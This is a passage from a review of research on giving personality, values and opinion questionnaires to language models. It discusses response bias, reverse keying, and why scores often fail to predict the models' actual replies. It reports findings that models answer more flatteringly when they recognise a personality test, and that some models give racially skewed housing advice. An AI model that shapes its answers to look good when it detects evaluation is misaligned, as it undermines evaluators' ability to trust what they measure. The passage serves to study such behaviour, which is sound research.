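To see whether real questionnaires behave this way, Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking to the five personality scales, for a total of 29 instruments. Some were self-report scales and others were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. If option B is always the risky choice in a lottery task, a preference for the label B can look like a preference for risk. The equivalent of reverse keying is to make A the risky choice in half the problems.

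Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated −.95 with the average correlation between items. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation was .61 and alpha ranged from .85 to .96, which most researchers would consider good or excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was about zero and alpha was sometimes negative, as low as −.52 on one task. In people, the corresponding correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation was −.41.

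The −.95 correlation alone would not prove that keying is the cause, because the instruments differ in other ways too and several are parts of the same questionnaire. It is convincing because it agrees with the forward-reverse correlations, which come from items within one questionnaire. It also stayed between −.83 and −.95 across ten prompting conditions, in which Meyer and colleagues varied whether the model saw earlier items, whether they took its answer from its text or its probabilities, and whether they reversed the answer options.

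High alpha can hide other faults too. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had three models answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as 100 different invented people. When the models could see their earlier answers, alpha averaged .94 for Llama 2 and .92 for GPT-4, above the .87 found in people. But factor analysis of the models' answers did not recover the five groups of items that appear in human data. Adding a factor for acquiescence gave a good or nearly good fit to people's answers, while the calculation never reached a solution for the models' answers.

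### Not always a bias towards agreeing

In people, this bias is usually called acquiescence, and some model results fit it. In a separate test with a 50-item inventory, Sühr and colleagues subtracted the mean of the recoded reverse-keyed items from the mean of the forward-keyed items and called the result "agree bias". It was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, compared with an average near zero in about a million people. This measure is twice the bias in Meyer and colleagues' formula, so the equivalent figures are 0.3 and 0.75. Acquiescence can also affect a study's main result. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) reports correlations of .44 to .64 between an acquiescence index and its main self-report measure.

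Other models lean toward "no" instead. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models classification questions about legal texts, such as whether a sentence is a definition. Each question appeared in a neutral form with two options and in several yes-or-no forms. In English, GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394 in the neutral form, but said "yes" only 1,417 times when asked whether it agreed with that option. The other four models also agreed less often than their neutral answers implied.

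Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no", whatever it means, but the counts seem better explained by a tendency to reject the suggested answer. When Braun asked GPT-4o whether it *disagreed* with the first option, "no" meant accepting it, so consistent answers would have included 2,129 noes, but it gave only 1,476. All five models gave fewer noes to this question than their neutral answers implied. Braun compared these noes with the neutral choices of the second option, which have the opposite meaning. In German and Polish there was no consistent pattern.

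The direction of response bias also varies between models on a single task. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from sentences with words such as "probably" and "might". Some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". To avoid mistaking this bias for skill, Hasan and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions where "yes" was correct and questions where "no" was correct, then used the lower figure as its score. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores zero. Balanced keying serves roughly the same purpose in a questionnaire. Only 9 of the 29 models scored better than random guessing.

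Meyer and colleagues likewise found some models pushed towards one end of the answer scale and others towards the opposite end. This counts against the popular explanation that training on human preferences teaches models to agree with the user, since such training should push them all the same way. Socially desirable answering doesn't explain the bias either, because this method counts it as part of the trait. The cause remains unknown. A standard correction for "yes-saying" would make some models' scores less accurate, so researchers should estimate the size and direction of each model's bias separately.

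### Studies that found the questionnaires reliable

Several studies are much more favourable to questionnaires for models. The most thorough is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* calls the result the first scientifically validated personality test framework for chatbots.

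Serapio-García and colleagues gave 18 models the 300-item inventory that Meyer and colleagues used, a 44-item inventory, and 11 questionnaires on related subjects such as aggression and creativity. They presented each item in 1,250 ways, combining 50 short descriptions of a person ("My favorite food is mushroom ravioli") with five instructions and five answer formats. Each combination counted as one respondent. Base models mostly failed, but in the larger instruction-trained models, reliability was high and scores on the two inventories agreed closely, with an average correlation of .90 for GPT-4o. Higher agreeableness scores also went with lower aggression scores, as in people.

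This evidence is better than a high alpha from an all-forward scale. The 300-item inventory is nearly balanced, so a bias that varied from one prompt to the next would have lowered its alpha. But the design cannot detect a constant bias. If a model adds 0.8 to every raw answer under all 1,250 prompts, and no answer hits the end of the scale, every correlation in the analysis is unchanged. The reliability and validity estimates here are all based on correlations, so the added 0.8 doesn't affect them, but it does shift the scores on any scale with unbalanced keying.

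The two studies are therefore compatible. Serapio-García and colleagues show that a capable model can play different people consistently across hundreds of items. Meyer and colleagues ask whether models differ in personality when nobody assigns them a role, and find that most of the measured difference is response bias. A researcher who wants to know what GPT-4o is like by default cannot rely on the first study.

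*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. It used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical test of 567 true-or-false statements, and checked whether adding psychological descriptions to the prompt moved the scores as expected. For example, a description of someone with no illusions about success should raise the depression score. In large instruction-trained models, strong descriptions moved scores in the expected direction 98 to 100 per cent of the time, and alpha was mostly around .8. But this test compares each model with its own baseline, which cancels out any constant bias, so it shows that the models follow the descriptions but not that their baseline scores are accurate.

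Unlike most questionnaires, the MMPI has a built-in check for contradictory answers to pairs of opposite statements. Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded Falcon-7B on the basis of this check, because it had answered "true" 96 per cent of the time. A milder bias can stay within the check's cut-off and still shift the scores.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the weakest of these designs in *AI Psychometrics*. They gave four models 13 statements about shopping on Amazon, covering the usefulness of product recommendations, their ease of use and the intention to buy again. All 13 are forward-keyed, so the study cannot separate trait from bias. Alpha reached .96 for GPT-4o, and Li and colleagues concluded that the models generally met the standards for validity.

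The source of the variation is a further problem. The models gave nearly the same answers every time, so Li and colleagues started each of 500 runs with a randomly chosen question and a random answer from 1 to 7. The model then answered the other questions with its earlier questions and answers in view. A model that simply stayed close to its earlier answers would score high in a run that started with a 7 and low in one that started with a 2, and across 500 runs that alone would produce a high alpha. GPT-4o did distinguish between the three subjects, since its scores on them correlated only .53 to .62 with one another. Still, a high alpha here mostly shows that the model kept its answers consistent with a random starting point, so it is weak evidence of a trait.

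### What the method leaves open

Models can still differ after response bias is removed. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how concrete or how moral each word seemed. They split the variation in the ratings into the models' shared view of each word, each model's constant tendency to rate high or low, its particular reactions to individual words, and noise. These particular reactions accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variation on average, from 4.8 per cent for how pleasant a word is to 34 per cent for how masculine or feminine it is. A model's unusual ratings on one quality also helped to predict its unusual ratings on others. So models differ in stable ways that a constant bias cannot explain, although nobody has shown that these differences predict what the models do elsewhere.

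Meyer and colleagues treated each model as a single respondent in its default state and set the temperature to zero, so their study doesn't cover assigned roles or the spread of sampled answers. They doubt that sampling would change much because the effects are so large. They tested only personality and risk-taking, and the bias was larger for risk-taking, so the figures may not apply to political or moral questionnaires. All 56 models had been through instruction training, so it is unclear whether the bias existed before it. The formula also omits other response habits, such as favouring the midpoint or the extremes. A model that answers 3 to everything gets a trait score of 3 and a bias score of zero, the same scores as an unbiased model with a moderate trait.

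For questionnaires with no reverse-keyed items, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items, an easy fix that nobody has yet tested. Reversing it on every item did not help in their experiments, because a constant bias still shifts all the scores in the same direction. With half reversed, a bias towards high numbers would raise some recoded scores and lower others, so researchers could estimate it without writing new statements. But a model biased towards the word "agree" would choose it wherever it appeared and whatever its number, and only statements with the opposite meaning would reveal that bias.

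## Judging what the score says about values, opinions and personality

Averaging over option orders and estimating the response bias gives a less distorted score, but that score may still predict nothing about how the model behaves. Likert cautioned that his scales measured only verbal behaviour, which leaves out most of what matters about people. A chatbot's behaviour is nearly all verbal, so a researcher can compare its questionnaire answers directly with what it writes when people ask it for help.

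### Values and personality in everyday replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with eight open models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They measured ten values, such as benevolence, security and power, with the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They measured the Big Five personality traits with 44-item and 10-item questionnaires. They counterbalanced the answer options throughout.

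Their other measure came from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real queries to chatbots, advice columns and Reddit, each with five possible replies. Earlier, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. If people who cared more about benevolence tended to identify with a reply (a correlation of at least .30), the dataset tags that reply with benevolence. Song and colleagues calculated the probability that each model would write each reply, then averaged the logarithms of those probabilities for each value and trait. This gave two rankings per model, one from the questionnaire and one from the replies. The average correlations between rankings were:

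| Comparison | Values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire and short questionnaire | .74 | .77 |
| Long questionnaire and replies | .31 | .26 |
| Short questionnaire and replies | .28 | .11 |

The questionnaires agree with each other much more closely than with the replies. Because the comparison uses rankings within each model, a response bias that raises every value equally can't explain the gap. The figures for single models vary widely, from −.50 to .90 for the longer personality questionnaire, but with only five traits to rank, one model's figure doesn't mean much.

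A long reply has a lower total probability than a short one, so a value could rank low just because its replies are long. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average probability per token, and the gap remained. A more serious objection is that the models did not write any of these replies. The researchers had each model write ten replies to each query, and the most probable of the five fixed replies typically ranked fourth among all fifteen. So at least one fixed reply was usually plausible, but the score also counts the other four, which a model might almost never write. Song and colleagues place their measure between a questionnaire and free writing.

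The tags carry some information about people. When Song and colleagues worked out the tags from four-fifths of the participants, the questionnaire scores of the remaining fifth predicted which replies those participants identified with. The link was modest, with value tags explaining 8 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings of the replies, against 2 per cent expected by chance. The tags explained no more of the variation in the models' probabilities than expected by chance. The comparison favours people somewhat, because rating a reply as similar to one's own thinking is another self-report.

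### Recognising what an item measures

On the questionnaires, by contrast, the models looked very consistent. The value an item was meant to measure explained 53 per cent of the variation in their answers, against 23 per cent expected by chance. For personality traits, the figures were 49 and 9 per cent. Song and colleagues suspected that the wording reveals what each item measures. An item about having "a forgiving nature" is about agreeableness, and a model that recognises this can answer all the agreeableness items alike.

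To test this, they showed models an item with the definition of a value or trait and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed matches and false ones. The models averaged between .69 and .83 on the four questionnaires but only .09 on the everyday queries and replies. The questionnaire scores show that models can recognise what an item measures, but not that they use this knowledge when answering. The everyday replies are a hard test because their tags come from statistical associations that a careful human reader might not guess either.

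The rewriting experiment is better evidence. Song and colleagues reworded all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires to make their subject less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have nothing left to say. For personality, the share of variation explained by the trait fell in all eight models, from 49 to 24 per cent overall. For values it fell only from 53 to 43 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Some of the drop may have occurred because a specific description can measure something narrower than the trait word it replaces. But the reworded questionnaires matched the everyday replies better, so less obvious wording seems worth trying.

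### Socially desirable answers

Recognition matters because a model that knows what an item measures can give the answer that people approve of. In the classic test, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, 2024) varied how many items of a 100-item Big Five questionnaire a model saw at once, from 1 to 20, and started a new conversation for each batch. Twenty items together are obviously from a personality test, which is hard to tell from a single item.

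GPT-4 gave more flattering answers when it received more survey items at once. When the batch size increased from one item to twenty, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift across the five traits was 0.82 points, or 1.20 times the standard deviation among people. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time.

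Larger batches also let a model make its answers consistent with one another, which could account for some of the shift. But telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test changed its answers to single items about as much as showing it five items at once, so recognizing the test probably has its own effect. A tendency to agree doesn't explain the whole shift either. When Salecha and colleagues reverse-keyed every item, this tendency should have made the scores less flattering, but they still became more flattering, though only by about half as much.

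Balanced keying therefore can't remove this bias, and a high alpha doesn't rule it out: alpha exceeded .8 on every trait in this experiment.

GPT-4 and its contemporaries are long out of date, and the newer evidence is less direct. Song and colleagues found that questionnaire profiles favoured benevolence and agreeableness over power and neuroticism. In all eight models, power ranked higher in the everyday replies than on the questionnaire. They also compared four base models with their instruction-trained versions. Training raised the share of variation explained by the value an item measures from 42 to 61 per cent with the original wording, but the share stayed at about 45 per cent when the wording made the value less obvious. Training seems to teach models particular answers to values they can recognise, but four pairs are too few to settle it.

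A flattering score doesn't prove bias. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, so a high agreeableness score may be accurate. A score that changes with the number of items asked at once is a warning sign, and researchers can easily check for this by asking the items both singly and together.

### Advice, reference letters and housing

Studies that let models write freely avoid the problem of fixed replies. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models this way. They took 155 questionnaire statements on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness and rewrote each as a statement about giving advice. From these they built 2,262 dilemmas, each with one action that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked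 their savings. Grok 4 recommended booking, while the human raters all preferred waiting.

All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because whoever writes the dilemmas decides how tempting the impulsive option is, so a set of dilemmas has no natural equivalent to the middle of a seven-point scale. A more serious problem is that the models' ranking by self-report often failed to predict their ranking by advice. The statements and dilemmas were closely matched, and the main comparison used only dilemmas that divided the human raters, so a model couldn't look inconsistent merely by giving obviously correct advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues plot these results without correlation coefficients, so it is hard to judge how badly the self-reports failed. They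 also made the models commit to one action in two sentences, since most would otherwise hedge, so the results describe what users get when they insist on a clear answer.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) studied behaviour with more obvious potential for harm. They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. The questionnaires seemed valid when compared with one another, since models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of .47), as theory predicts. They then had the models write reference letters for invented men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores had weak or negative correlations with all of this behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with lower scores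 tended to behave in more sexist or racist ways.

The housing result is the more convincing of the two. Jung and colleagues compared the neighbourhoods recommended to users whose messages were identical except for their race, using an index of seven measures, such as income and unemployment. The gap in favour of white users was 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 3.21 for the 72-billion-parameter version. Within model families, larger models tended to have lower racism scores and wider gaps. Perhaps larger models contain more information about American neighbourhoods, which would explain the gap without any hostile attitude. Either way, Black users get worse recommendations, and the questionnaire scores did not reveal this.

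The reference letters are weaker evidence. Jung and colleagues counted stereotyped words, and their list of "communal" words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so a letter about a woman can look more communal because of its pronouns alone. The models' scores also fell in a narrow range, from 1.42 to 1.75, where 1 means no stereotyping. Order effects add noise too, since only 19 per cent of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to the sexism questionnaire stayed the same when the options were reversed. Such noise normally weakens a correlation without making it negative, but with only 16 models in the behavioural comparison, chance could have made it negative.

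### Opinions and the form of the answer

When models are asked for opinions, the question format can change which one looks biased. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) tested three small models with multiple-choice, Likert and free-text versions of the same questions. One passage describes a girl who finds her maths class too easy and a boy who is afraid of failing it. Asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" in the multiple-choice version, strongly disagreed that the boy was in the Likert version, and wrote "The boy" in free text.

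Across 360 such questions, Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. Some of that improvement may come from evasion, because refusals and vague replies counted as "unknown". On questions with too little information to answer, a model with many extreme Likert answers could still average close to zero, because agreement with stereotypes and agreement with their opposites cancelled out.

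The rankings also reversed on 158 opinion questions from American surveys. Mistral's answers were closest to the public's in multiple choice and free text but furthest away on Likert items, and Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Merzlyakova and colleagues attribute part of this to how they calculated the Likert results. They turned each option into its own statement, averaged the model's agreement with each and rescaled the averages to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks whether men or women are more honest in office, and a model picks "no difference" every time, giving that option a share of 100 per cent. On five-point items, the same model strongly agrees with "no difference" (1 on a scale from 0 to 1) and mildly disagrees that men or women are better (0.25 each). After rescaling, the shares are 67, 17 and 17 per cent, which makes the same view look like that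 of a divided public.

Likert scores match free-text answers more closely when both formats cover the same political issues. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about subjects such as immigration, abortion and climate policy, on five-point scales and in free text. For the seven open-weight models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of .58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6 per cent of cases. That is a useful level of agreement, but in nearly three cases out of ten, the format would change which side a researcher placed the model on.

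The five-point format also exaggerated the effect of loaded words. Changes such as replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" made open-weight models switch sides in 24.0 per cent of five-point comparisons but only 9.8 per cent of free-text ones. Two recent closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, almost never switched sides on the five-point scale, but GPT-6 Luna did 20.9 per cent of the time.

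Models' opinions also depend on who is asking. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues added a short biography of the user to the five-point questions. The average answer differed between liberal and conservative users by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.47 for Gemma 3 27B. A survey that doesn't describe the user measures only one of the positions a model will take with real users, so a political audit should vary the user as well as the wording.

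Asking for free text doesn't by itself make a survey question a realistic task. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes with statements from 15 questionnaires. The models answered on Likert scales, discussed the same statements in free text, chose actions in short scenarios, and wrote political texts in response to ordinary requests. On the Likert scales, every model gave a substantial share of authoritarian answers. In free text, the share still ranged from 15 per cent for YandexGPT to 79 per cent for GigaChat, with wide margins of error. The rates were much lower only in the ordinary writing tasks.

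Ordinary requests may give models fewer chances to express such views, although restricting the analysis to riskier subjects made no consistent difference. The Likert rates should also be compared with a better baseline than the zero Einwiller and colleagues use. A model choosing at random on a five-point scale would give an authoritarian answer 40 per cent of the time, so a rate of 20 or 30 per cent could come partly from noise.

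### Are people any more predictable?

Defenders of questionnaires can fairly reply that people don't act in line with their answers either. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people in the United States the 40-item values questionnaire and a set of dilemmas drawn from Reddit posts. Each dilemma offered four actions that expressed different values. Questionnaire scores correlated with choices at .32 for the models and .41 for the people.

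So a correlation of about .3 isn't enough to dismiss a questionnaire for models while accepting it for people. But these correlations are calculated across only ten values, and with ten data points a correlation of .41 is compatible with anything from about −.3 to .8, so the study can't show whether models are more or less predictable than people. The choices may also mostly reflect which action was the most sensible. The models' choices were almost identical to one another, and the average person's choices correlated .99 with theirs.

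That near-identity makes models hard to compare. In the study by Huang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's questionnaire profile stood out from those of the other nine models, but its choices did not, so the difference in scores did not predict a difference in choices.

A questionnaire that predicts behaviour weakly can still be valuable in a study of thousands of people, because individual errors average out, but somebody choosing a chatbot needs to know about one model. The comparison with people is therefore a good defence of research on broad patterns across many respondents. It doesn't justify choosing one model over another by its score, unless somebody has shown that the questionnaire ranks models correctly on the relevant behaviour.

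### Tracking one model over time

A fixed questionnaire might still show how a model changes between versions, even if the score itself is hard to interpret. A constant response bias would cancel out when one version's score is subtracted from the other's, but bias tends to be smaller in more capable models. If it falls from 0.5 points to 0.2 in the new version, the score on a scale with no reverse-keyed items will fall by 0.3 even if the trait is unchanged. Researchers therefore need to estimate the bias and the order effect again for each version, using the same prompts and settings.

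A change in score also has to match a change in behaviour, and the evidence is discouraging. When Song and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-trained versions, scores on socially approved values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons on the questionnaire but in only 7 of 12 in everyday replies. The replies changed in a similar way across the model pairs, but the questionnaire scores did not reflect that change. Einwiller and colleagues also found a mismatch across four training stages of Olmo 3, an open model. The instruction-trained versions gave more authoritarian answers than the base model on Likert items but fewer in realistic tasks.

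However, instruction training changes a model drastically, and neither study compared successive releases of a finished chatbot. If a bias-corrected score jumps suddenly between such releases, it is reasonable to examine the model's replies to real requests. A steady score doesn't make this check unnecessary, because the replies can change while the score stays the same.
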